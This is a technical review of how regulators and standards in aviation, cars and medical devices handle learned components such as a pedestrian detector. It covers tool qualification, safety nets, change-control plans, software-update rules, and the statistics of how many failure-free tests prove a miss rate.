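Aviation has no binding rules for learned components yet, but the drafts are well advanced. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act. It contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

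In the meantime, EASA offers guidance in a concept paper. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

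The concept paper extends the V-model into a W, adding phases for training the model and verifying the learning process. Applicants must estimate how far performance on new inputs may fall short of performance during development, and show that the model behaves stably throughout its operational design domain. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements passed down from level to level may not fully describe how such a system behaves. The W-shaped process therefore keeps the step-by-step checks but extends them to the data and training.

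Developers also need an industry standard that explains how to meet such rules. In 2019, SAE International, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee to develop one. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the committee's first report concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. The committee's main document is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when the target publication date was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, completed after EASA released its June draft, still describes the standard as forthcoming. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for supporting information and for an analysis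 of what the standard lacks on reinforcement learning.

### No agreed methods, and tools that nobody can qualify

Kosenkov and colleagues' category "absence of principles and practices" differs from a gap because the rule may exist and be clear, but engineers lack a method or tool for meeting it. A problem belongs in this category if a method that every assessor accepted would solve it without any change to the rules. One example is the lack of a method for getting from vehicle risk to component error rate.

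Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues surveyed 129 people in 2019 and reported the results in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025). DO-178C and ISO 26262 were established by the time of the survey, but guidelines specific to autonomous systems appeared only several years later.

These standards are especially awkward to apply to development tools. If a tool could introduce or miss an error and nobody checks its output, engineers must qualify it by showing that it works as specified. In aviation they follow the standard DO-330. A library for training neural networks does a similar job to a code generator, because it produces the weights that determine what the detector does. But qualification requires a specification of the tool and records of tests against it, and developers of general-purpose libraries rarely write these with a safety assessor in mind. They also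 release new versions often, and the libraries usually rely on closed software for graphics processors. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found DO-330 limited for machine learning and recommended adapting it to data management and training.

Teams can avoid qualifying a tool by checking everything it produces. EASA applies this principle in approved aviation organisations, where an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Nobody can fully verify a pedestrian detector, because the test images are only a sample of the scenes it will process. A team can leave the training library out of the car and run the trained weights with a small, hand-written program that it can review in the usual way. This removes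 the risk that the library will fail on the road, but not the risk that an error in the library affected the weights during training.

### Learned components at low criticality

DO-178C sets fewer requirements for software whose failure would be less serious, so some of the requirements that are difficult for machine learning do not apply at lower levels. Level D software, whose failure has only minor effects on the aircraft, needs no structural coverage. Researchers have fitted selected learned components, including a classifier for runway signs, into existing processes up to Level C, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, but standard methods are insufficient above that level.

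Sridhar and colleagues proposed a procedure for Level D and tried part of it on Air Sight, a system that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles in images from surveillance aircraft. The procedure applies DO-178C to the ordinary software and adds checks of the data, the model and how operators use it. The trial showed that the dataset was missing information on lighting and weather, that detection was weaker in noisy images, and that the system's decisions were hard to interpret when the scene changed quickly.

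The procedure combines the results into a weighted score from 0 to 100, where 90 or more means "optimal assurance" and less than 60 means "insufficient assurance". This total can hide a serious weakness. The weights depend on the system, but if they were equal, three processes that score 100 and one that scores 20 would average 80, which counts as "strong assurance", even if the 20 is for verification. A minimum score for each process would solve the problem.

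The approach works only if engineers train the network beforehand and keep it fixed in operation, the ordinary software can meet DO-178C unchanged, and a failure would have only minor consequences. Air Sight may not meet the last condition. Level D concerns effects on the aircraft, but the researchers note that the system may influence tactical decisions, so mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one could endanger people on the ground. A pedestrian detector that triggers full braking would not meet the condition either, because both of its main types of failure can kill people.

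### Safety nets

A safety net makes a neural network's errors harmless by finding all of them in advance and storing the correct answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests the idea on simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. Engineers calculate the best advice, such as "climb", for each combination of distance, direction and speed, and store the results in a table. Even a heavily reduced table for the real system would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB.

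Neural networks can learn such a table and take up less space, but they get some entries wrong. The researchers therefore ran every entry through the networks and saved the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the software searches these corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
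| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections needed, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Networks and corrections together | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The researchers checked every entry, so they did not have to estimate how the networks would perform on unseen ones. They argue that this meets EASA's objectives on verification and performance with new inputs, regardless of how good the networks are. The check should also make qualifying the training library less important, because any error the library caused would appear as a wrong entry. The team would instead have to trust the program that makes the comparison.

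The guarantee requires a finite list of inputs and a table with the right answer for each. In flight, the software rounds the actual situation to the nearest entry. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, on average nine degrees apart. The guarantee does not cover whether the advice is right for an aircraft whose direction falls between two of these values. An earlier study proved agreement over continuous regions, but only at fixed speeds and for a single value of the time to closest approach.

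The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger table than those in the study. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would need about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets need. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. They present the work as a demonstration of the method and expect a version for the real system to be considerably larger.

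A pedestrian detector meets neither condition. Even at 10 by 10 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible images, and no table records which of them show a pedestrian. SMIRK's safety cage can reject images that look unlike the training data, but it has no list of the detector's mistakes to correct.

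## Approval of systems that keep changing

When engineers cannot list a detector's mistakes in advance, they discover some of them on the road and correct them in the next version. But an approval applies to the version the authority examined. A carmaker with a better detector ready a month later may have to keep selling the old one until somebody has checked the new one.

Agile development means building software in short cycles that each end with a working product, and accepting new requirements along the way. DevOps joins development with operation, so that data from products in use feed into frequent releases. Companies that work this way need what Angermeir and Moyón call continuous compliance, in which engineers check conformity throughout development instead of in one large effort before a release. The researchers consider manual compliance work too slow for this.

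### Changing software, surroundings and rules

In the formula D, S ⊨ R, assumptions about the world (D) and the machine's behaviour (S) together guarantee the requirement (R). Retraining a model changes S, new kinds of traffic change D, and a revised standard changes R. Any one of these changes can break the guarantee, even if the other two terms stay the same. Engineers notice changes in the surroundings and changes in the rules in different ways and respond to them with different work, although Kosenkov and colleagues put both in one category.

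Suppose a team retrains its pedestrian detector on additional night images. The hand-written code stays the same, but nearly all the learned numbers change. The detector may now miss people it used to find, so test results from before the retraining can't be relied on for the new version.

Electric scooters can invalidate an approval argument even if the software stays the same. SMIRK's operational design domain assumes that pedestrians move at less than 15 km/h. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel at 20 km/h. At that speed, the rider covers about 22 metres in the four seconds before a collision, four times as far as someone walking, and may still be behind a parked van when the system has to decide whether to brake. Because the code has not changed, the carmaker's change process does not trigger a new analysis, and the carmaker learns of the problem only if it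 monitors its cars or the streets.

The rules also change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists a French proposal from April 2026 to amend 15 UN regulations, including No. 152 on emergency braking. Transitional provisions usually protect existing approvals for a time, so a carmaker may have to maintain two sets of requirements for the same function. New standards are especially likely to change. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, quotes an interviewee who expects that critics will find errors in ISO/PAS 8800 and that later versions will correct them. A team that follows the 2024 text closely would then have to redo part of its work, which may explain why companies hesitate to adopt the standard.

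### Where short cycles disrupt safety work

*A Systematic Literature Review on Application of Agile Software Development Process Models* (Maqsood, Choma and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 papers on agile methods in safety-critical development, selected from 543. For their thesis, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 people, mostly safety engineers or researchers, about car software. They then drew diagrams from the answers and asked another six people to assess them.

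Risk analysis is hard to keep up to date because it covers the whole system, so even a small software change can oblige engineers to consider its effects on other functions and on the hardware. They often keep several analyses, such as one that works back from an accident to its causes and another that works forward from each component failure, and update each by hand. Under time pressure, they put off these updates. A functional safety engineer in the thesis said that developers fairly often write the program first and leave the safety group to finish the hazard analysis later, and called the practice "reprehensible". If a team analyses the hazards of its pedestrian detector only after training it, the analysis cannot influence which images the team collects for that training.

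Documents are missing for a similar reason. The Agile Manifesto of 2001 puts working software ahead of comprehensive documentation, and another interviewee had seen teams leave the requirements until the end. When those teams then tried to write the missing documents, they saw ISO 26262 as slowing them down.

Traceability is the most discussed problem in the agile literature. It appears in 35 of the 72 papers that Maqsood and colleagues reviewed, while requirements appear in 20 and testing in 10. A team that rewords a requirement in its fourth cycle can easily leave a test from the second cycle linked to the old wording. Nouri and colleagues point out that for a learned component, the records must also show which dataset produced which version of the model. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the scooter images went into the version that passed the tests.

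Audits normally take place near the end of a project, but continuous development has no end. One interviewee in the thesis said that writing a safety case for each of thousands of updates makes no sense, and that auditors are usually reasonable and accept evidence that the team is doing some of the work. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld think this defeats the purpose of an audit. They are right if auditors accept activity in place of evidence, but an auditor who examined the process and a sample of the updates could still find systematic weaknesses. However, a team that works in short cycles also changes its process, replacing tests, tools and release criteria. An audit in January may therefore not apply to the process in June unless the team records those changes as carefully as changes to the code.

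The usual remedy is a hybrid of planned and agile development. Maqsood and colleagues conclude that no agile method suits safety-critical systems without modification, and that teams should complete the requirements and planning first, then build the rest in cycles. In one project they cite, combining the V-model with agile practices produced medical device software 7% faster, a modest gain. Medical devices are the most common field in the review, partly because their software is smaller than that of cars or aircraft. A hybrid does little for a detector whose new requirements, such as recognising scooter riders, emerge only after release.

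The evidence for these frictions is uneven. The 72 papers date from 2001 to 2020, so they predate much of the work on certifying machine learning. Two-thirds of the first 12 interviewees worked in Sweden, and the thesis relies on what people said rather than on direct inspection of development pipelines or compliance documents. Few interviewees had practical experience with ISO/PAS 8800, so many answers concern ISO 26262. The thesis suggests that teams set fixed compliance checkpoints within their development cycles, which is sensible but untested.

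### The DevSafeOps review

Nouri and colleagues use the name DevSafeOps for DevOps with safety work built into each cycle. They searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Google Scholar for publications that mentioned safety, automated driving, either DevOps or its machine learning counterpart MLOps, and either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. They set no date limit, and the earliest publication they found is from 2015. One researcher assessed all the results. A second checked every included publication and a sample of the excluded ones, and the two never disagreed.

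The review reports 319 extracted studies, but its tables matching challenges to solutions cite only about 60 works. The researchers also read voluntary safety reports from companies that develop automated vehicles. They sorted the challenges into 11 clusters and matched a solution to a challenge only if the original publication did so.

| Cluster | Challenge | Main solutions proposed |
|---|---|---|
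| Separate workflows | Safety experts and developers work apart, which delays releases | Put someone with safety knowledge in the development team |
| Requirement updates | Every cycle adds, changes or removes requirements | Use data alongside written requirements |
| Safety analysis | Engineers update several separate analyses by hand | Link the analyses to design and field data; draft them with language models |
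| Software architecture | The architecture changes more slowly than the software, and faults can spread | Separate safety-related software from the rest |
| Verification and validation | Thorough testing does not fit into short cycles | Simulation, trials in the background, gradual release, automated tests |
| Operation | Cars meet unforeseen situations, and models become outdated | Monitor cars in use and report incidents |
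| Safety argumentation | Each change can invalidate the safety case | Build the case step by step and in modules |
| Certification and assessment | Outside assessors review the work late, so teams wait | Make assessment part of the development pipeline |
| Change impact analysis | A change in one place can affect the whole system | Automation, system models and traceability |
| Tooling | Safety tools are outdated and poorly connected | Open interfaces and better displays |
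| Effects across fields | Measures for safety and security can contradict each other | Engineer both together |

The support for these solutions varies. Safety argumentation has eight solutions, while certification has one, from a single publication. The cluster on effects across fields rests on one earlier study led by Nouri. Software engineers have evidently written more about how to maintain a safety case than about how to get an authority to accept its next version. The researchers found no publication that questioned any of the proposed solutions, even in the well-covered clusters. Since the field has so few tests in real companies, this probably means that the solutions haven't been examined closely enough.

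Several problems remain open. Nouri and colleagues found that nobody had yet explored whether data could replace written safety requirements, and that existing standards do not cover cars that keep learning without constraints while in use. Simulation results are hard to match with reality, and more precise simulations take more computing time. Language models can draft a hazard analysis, but a model may do well on published examples only because it saw them in training. Researchers still need to study how well any of the solutions work and how much of each challenge they cover.

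Interviewees in the thesis also reported compliance problems throughout the development cycle, which gives the review some support. But the thesis is not fully independent of the review, because one of the review's co-authors supervised it and another examined it.

### Approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to get authorisation for certain changes before they make them. Congress added specific provisions for this to the law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write the necessary plan, which the manufacturer submits together with the device. It has three parts:

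- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance that the manufacturer expects from the changed device.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

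For example, the maker of a network that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, and promise to release a new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the authorised one with no more false alarms. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, so the maker would normally test the new version on scans from hospitals that did not supply training images. If it passes, the maker can release it without another submission. Extending the network to a different organ would fall outside the plan, and the maker would generally need a new authorisation.

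The plan can also cover models that update themselves automatically. In the United States, a company can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change plan, the company must compare its device with the version from before any changes under the plan. This keeps pre-approved changes from gradually shifting the benchmark for other products.

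The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the three parts, and the FDA has drafted similar guidance for medical devices in general.

The method works best for changes that someone can foresee. Ten years ago, a carmaker with such a plan could have promised to retrain its detector on more pedestrians, but it probably would not have listed electric scooters. It could have listed "new road users" instead, but without specific acceptance criteria, because nobody knew how fast they would move or what they would look like.

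The EU AI Act contains a similar idea. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider must also describe how it will keep the system compliant, but the Act gives less detail than the FDA on what this plan should contain.

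Whether an unplanned retraining counts as a substantial modification depends on whether it affects compliance, which a provider can hardly know without repeating much of the original testing. The definition may therefore spare providers a second formal assessment but not much work. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk diagnostic system, for example by retraining it on its own scans, takes on the provider's duties. These rules do not apply directly to cars, which have their own rules on updates.

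### One retraining under the UN update rules

For cars, the authority examines how the manufacturer manages software updates. Under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system and an approval for each vehicle type. The objective is to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. The closest standard is ISO 24089, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

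Suppose a carmaker has sold cars with the pedestrian detector under a Regulation No. 152 approval, then learns from road reports that the detector misses scooter riders. The team retrains the network with added images of riders, then has to identify which cars can take the update. An interviewee in the Chalmers thesis warned that this is difficult because new software for one control unit must work with the software in all the others, and companies sell too many variants to test every combination.

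Next, the team checks whether the update affects the approval. The regulation names three points to consider:

1. **The information package.** The documents held by the authority may need new entries, for example if they describe the detector as recognising only pedestrians.
2. **The test results.** The pedestrian tests used the old network, so the team cannot assume that the results still cover the car.
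3. **The functions.** Braking for scooter riders may go beyond the approved function, and the same network still has to detect pedestrians.

If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer contacts the authority, which can accept the change based on the documents or require new tests before extending the approval. The manufacturer must also keep a record of every update. The record for this update might read as follows.

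| Required information | Entry for the retrained detector |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recognise people on electric scooters |
| Systems or functions it may affect | Emergency braking |
| Which of them have type approval | Emergency braking, under Regulation No. 152 |
| Effect on the approval requirements | Possible, because the network also detects pedestrians |
| Effect on approval parameters | None, if speed range and braking force stay the same |
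| Whether the manufacturer sought approval | Yes, an extension |
| How and when installation can take place | By mobile network, while the car is parked |
| Safe and secure installation | Confirmed after trials on each supported variant |
| Verification and validation | Passed: old pedestrian tests repeated, scooter tests added |

Before installation, the owner must be told what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take. If driving during the installation could be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure that the car cannot be driven. The car's software also carries an identification number linked to the approval, according to the testing company UL. Under the newer version of the regulation, updates to registered cars require such a number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses, according to an interpretation document in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. An inspector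 could therefore use the number for Regulation No. 152 to check whether a car has approved braking software.

The point about test results causes the most trouble for machine learning because the regulation's list does not specify how much a network may change before its results are no longer valid. A strict authority could require new tests after every retraining, at least 30% of them physical under Regulation No. 152, while a lenient one might accept a simulated comparison of the old and new versions.

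The manufacturer also makes the first judgement about whether anything relevant has changed, and a company in a hurry may persuade itself that nothing has. The records and the audit of the management system are meant to discourage this. Several countries' delegations nevertheless opposed automatic mutual recognition of these certificates, according to a UN working party report on GlobalAutoRegs, so a certificate from one country may not satisfy the authority in another.

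The FDA's approach would suit a carmaker that retrains its detector every month on more images of pedestrians, because the carmaker could agree on the tests with the authority just once. The UN approach suits the scooters better, because the same three points apply to updates that nobody foresaw.

### Does faster development reduce safety?

There are good reasons to think speed and safety conflict. Nouri and colleagues cite a report that updating the safety case can take up to two weeks for a single bug fix and longer for a new feature. A team that releases weekly must either speed up this work or skip some of it. Nouri and colleagues also mention the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers put speed and competitiveness ahead of thorough safety work, with fatal results. But the aircraft was developed conventionally, so it is better evidence that commercial pressure is dangerous than that short development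 cycles are.

A counterargument is that slow correction also harms people, because a known fault stays on the road until the update arrives. Some companies describe very fast update cycles in the safety reports that Nouri and colleagues read. Kodiak says it compares each week's latest software with its current stable version and adopts it if safety improves significantly. AutoX says simulation and other efficient tests allowed it to update its software within two days. These company accounts do not show whether the updates prevented accidents.

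Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector fault causes 30 additional hazardous events a year across a carmaker's fleet. If a full review takes six months, 15 events happen before the fault is corrected. Correcting it within two weeks would reduce this to about one, preventing about 14 events.

Suppose that the full review would catch every new fault, but the quick update has a probability *q* of introducing one that is ten times as frequent, causing 300 events a year. If the company notices and removes it after a month, it causes 25 events, so the expected harm is 25*q* events. The quick update is then safer if *q* is below 14/25, or 56%. If the new fault goes unnoticed for six months, it causes 150 events, and the limit falls to 14/150, or about 9%.

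Whether fast updates help therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company notices its own mistakes. The case for them is stronger for a carmaker that monitors its fleet well than for one that releases updates and waits for complaints. For the same reason, a company should be able to withdraw an update as fast as it can send one.

Some tests can lower *q* without much delay. In shadow mode, the new detector processes real images in customers' cars while the old one still controls the brakes. Engineers then study the cases where the two disagree. This would reveal a pedestrian that only the old version recognised, but not a scooter rider that both missed. In a canary release, a small random group of cars gets the update first. That limits the harm from a bad version, although the pedestrians in front of those cars have not agreed to take part. The update also still needs any approval the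 law requires.

Until a retrained model is ready, a company can also restrict where or when the function works. It might, for example, prevent a car from driving itself on streets with many scooters. Restricting an emergency brake in the same way could lead to deaths, because switching the brake off on those streets would also remove protection for pedestrians whom the old detector still recognises.

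## Proving compliance with evidence

The challenge of provability is that a carmaker has to convince an assessor that a new version of its detector meets the rules before releasing it. A detector that is safe enough can still fail at this step because nobody kept the right records or because its dangerous errors are too rare to measure.

Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2014), in *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification*, reviewed 218 studies and sorted safety evidence, such as test results, specifications and proof of staff competence, into 49 basic types. They define safety evidence as information that helps build confidence that a system operates safely and helps show that it meets a standard. They add that evidence can seldom serve as definitive proof for a large system. Standards require "adequate" evidence but are vague about what that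 means.

### What evidence has to be

The table lists six properties that an assessor can reasonably expect, with examples of how evidence about the pedestrian detector might lack them.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Covers every requirement and hazard | The team tested for missed pedestrians but not for ghost braking |
| Sufficient | Is strong enough for the claim | 500 successful tests support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000 |
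| Traceable | Links each result to a requirement, a dataset and a software version | The test report omits the version of the model |
| Trustworthy | Comes from sound methods and unbiased people | Developers chose the model by its score on the verification images |
| Current | Applies to the present version and conditions of use | The results predate the last retraining |
| Small enough to review | Lets an assessor check the reasoning in the time available | The team hands over thousands of pages of logs without a summary |

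These properties can conflict. Another 10,000 test runs may make the evidence sufficient but also harder to review. To keep the evidence trustworthy, Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the final validation data, because developers who see the score after every change can adapt the system to those data even without training on them.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear safety and civil aviation. These bodies expect the evidence for a robot to include simulation combined with physical tests, explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and proof that a human can intervene. They also expect tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent, and the amount of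 evidence to match the complexity of the robot's function. The report gives no quantities, so a team can't use it to determine how much evidence to collect.

### Evidence about the process and the product

Process evidence documents how a team worked, for example through review minutes, audit reports and records of the hazard analysis. Product evidence concerns the finished system and includes test results, field data and mathematical proofs. A team can follow every prescribed step and still train a detector that misses children because its training data included too few images of them.

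For ordinary software, assessors rely heavily on process evidence. Ganesh Pai explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and set them only for hardware, which can fail at random. Werling and colleagues also rely on process evidence to address programming errors, because no statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted.

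A failure probability makes more sense for a learned component. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the randomness in its failures comes from which images reach it on the road. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

Process evidence is still necessary because a good test result means little if the test images were also in the training data. Only records of how the team handled the data can rule this out.

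### How many tests without a failure are enough?

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with an unknown probability *p* in each critical encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of *n* encounters without a single miss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

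*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true miss rate were higher than 3/*n*, the detector would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through *n* encounters without a miss. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the earlier target of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

The same reasoning works for rates per hour. The chance of no missed events in *T* hours at a rate *λ* is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ missed events per hour therefore requires about 30 million hours without one.

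If the detector misses once, the calculation must include the chance of exactly one miss:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is *p* ≈ 4.7/*n*, so a single miss raises the bound by more than half.

| Misses | Upper bound | Encounters needed for 10⁻⁴ | Hours needed for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 | 47 million |
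| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 | 63 million |

The team has to choose its row before testing. If it plans to stop after 30,000 encounters without a miss but continue to 47,000 if there is one, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A detector that barely meets the target will usually fail the test. A detector with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of proving compliance, a manufacturer therefore needs a detector much better than the rule requires.

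Repetitive tests weaken the result. Suppose the team runs its 30,000 tests with only 300 different pedestrians, 100 times each. If success depended entirely on a person's size and clothing, the repetitions would add no evidence, and the bound would be 3/300, or 1%, instead of 0.01%. In practice, lighting and background vary too, so the true bound lies between the two.

A clean record also applies only to the version that produced it, so after retraining, the team has to restart the count unless it can justify keeping the old results.

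### Why road testing alone cannot suffice

If a car has one critical encounter in 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, collecting 30,000 of them also takes 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 test cars, each driving eight hours every day, would need about ten years. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for this problem, which arises when a company builds a system first and then tries to prove its safety only by driving. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

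1. The tolerated failure rate is so low that, without other evidence, proving it takes tens of millions of hours.
2. Those hours must come from the version up for approval, in conditions that represent its later use.
3. A manufacturer cannot drive that much before it releases the version or replaces it with the next one.
4. Road testing alone therefore cannot prove before release that the system meets the target.

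Frequent updates strengthen the third premise. To test a new version every month, about 41,000 cars would have to drive day and night.

Stricter safety targets require more evidence. In an illustrative example by Werling and colleagues, human drivers cause ten fatalities in a billion hours, and proving that an automated system does no worse would take 300 million hours without a fatality.

Road tests are still useful because they can expose a bad detector quickly. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians has a 95% chance of missing at least one pedestrian in 300 encounters. Road tests also put the system in situations nobody thought to specify.

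### Can other evidence replace the driving?

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. If 1% of real encounters involve something the simulator cannot reproduce, such as reflections on a wet coat, a detector with a perfect record in simulation could still have a real miss rate as high as 1%, a hundred times the target. Borg and colleagues found that generating SMIRK's training images in a simulator particularly limited the value of the negative examples, which teach the detector what is not a pedestrian. This is unsurprising, since a simulated road contains only the objects that somebody has modelled.

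Prior evidence can shorten the test if the assessor accepts it. If the previous version completed 20,000 encounters without a miss and all of them count towards testing the new one, 10,000 more are enough. If only half count, the team needs 20,000 more. However, there is no agreed way to decide how much a retrained network has in common with its predecessor.

Runtime monitoring, which checks the system while it operates, can lower the reliability that the detector must demonstrate. If an independent monitor catches nine out of ten misses, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and demonstrating that rate takes only about 3,000 encounters without a miss, plus tests of the monitor. SMIRK's safety cage cannot catch misses because it examines only what the detector has already reported as a pedestrian. It can prevent ghost braking, but if it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, it creates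 another miss. Catching misses requires something that can trigger the brakes without the detector, such as a second sensor.

Engineers can also prove parts of the system correct. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a robot for inspecting rooms with radioactive material. Separate software monitors whether the robot obeys its safety rules and intervenes if it does not. Engineers verify this software mathematically. In a car, they could prove that the software always commands full braking once the detector and the safety cage have confirmed a pedestrian. The proof would cover every possible input to that step. The detector, which is the hardest part of the system, has no complete specification to prove it against, so engineers still have to test it.

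Large fleets challenge the third premise. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove ten hours a day, together they would drive about 29 million hours in a year. But these hours would come from several companies, many software versions and selected cities. The cars were also already in service, so the data can support an expansion but could not have justified the first release.

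A large carmaker could instead run the new detector in shadow mode. A million customers who each drive 300 hours a year would supply 30 million hours in about five weeks. The carmaker would then have to establish how many pedestrians the detector missed. Checking this reliably is a bigger obstacle for such a company than collecting enough driving hours, but a small supplier faces both obstacles.

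### How BMW combined its evidence

The framework behind BMW's traffic-jam system avoids the approval trap by testing components separately and calculating how their errors combine. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors (camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The researchers estimate each sensor's miss probability as

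(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The system fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

By the same method, a team that tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach this estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

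The formula gives an average over the plausible miss rates, which is lower than the 95% upper bound. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the average is about 0.1% and the bound is 0.3%. The researchers calculate that proving a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ takes two million successful trials, but at 95% confidence it would take six million. An assessor should ask whether a manufacturer has used the average or the bound.

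Whether the sensors fail independently matters even more. If heavy rain raised each sensor's miss rate to 5% in one encounter out of 100, those encounters alone would add about 7 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, more than six times the calculated total. Yet they would cause only one miss per sensor in every 2,000 encounters overall, so testing the sensors separately could easily fail to reveal the problem. Werling and colleagues give real examples of this danger, such as stationary objects that both radar and lidar can confuse with the background.

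Their framework therefore includes experiments to find which conditions affect the sensors. In one example with artificial data, a team varies four factors, including speed and rain, one at a time in 100 runs and misses the effect of a stationary vehicle's angle. Testing all 16 combinations of the factors six times each takes only 96 runs, reveals this effect and narrows the uncertainty by about a third.

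The measurements then go into a simulation that calculates risk without generating camera images. It draws random but realistic combinations of speed, detection distance and braking error, and calculates how often they cause a collision and an injury. In another example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. In the first simulation, the risk of severe or fatal injury is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, seven times the limit for all situations together. The main cause is the car's speed, so the engineers limit how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

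After release, BMW monitors its customers' cars for deviations from the calculated behaviour and can switch the function off on particular stretches of road. The approval of BMW's system suggests that an authority will accept this mixture of evidence. But the published figures are illustrative, and the researchers give no field data to support their statement that the system operates within expected norms, so outsiders can't check whether the risk estimate was right.

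### From a safety objective to errors per image

Pai's study addresses how to translate a limit for the whole system into one for the learned component, a step that Werling and colleagues find missing in the car standards. In the aircraft example, a detector identifies "No Entry" signs at an airport so that the system can warn the pilots. The safety analysis allows the detector to miss a sign in no more than one of every 5,000 taxi operations.

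The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images and the images are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is

Σ C(12, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵, for *i* from 7 to 12

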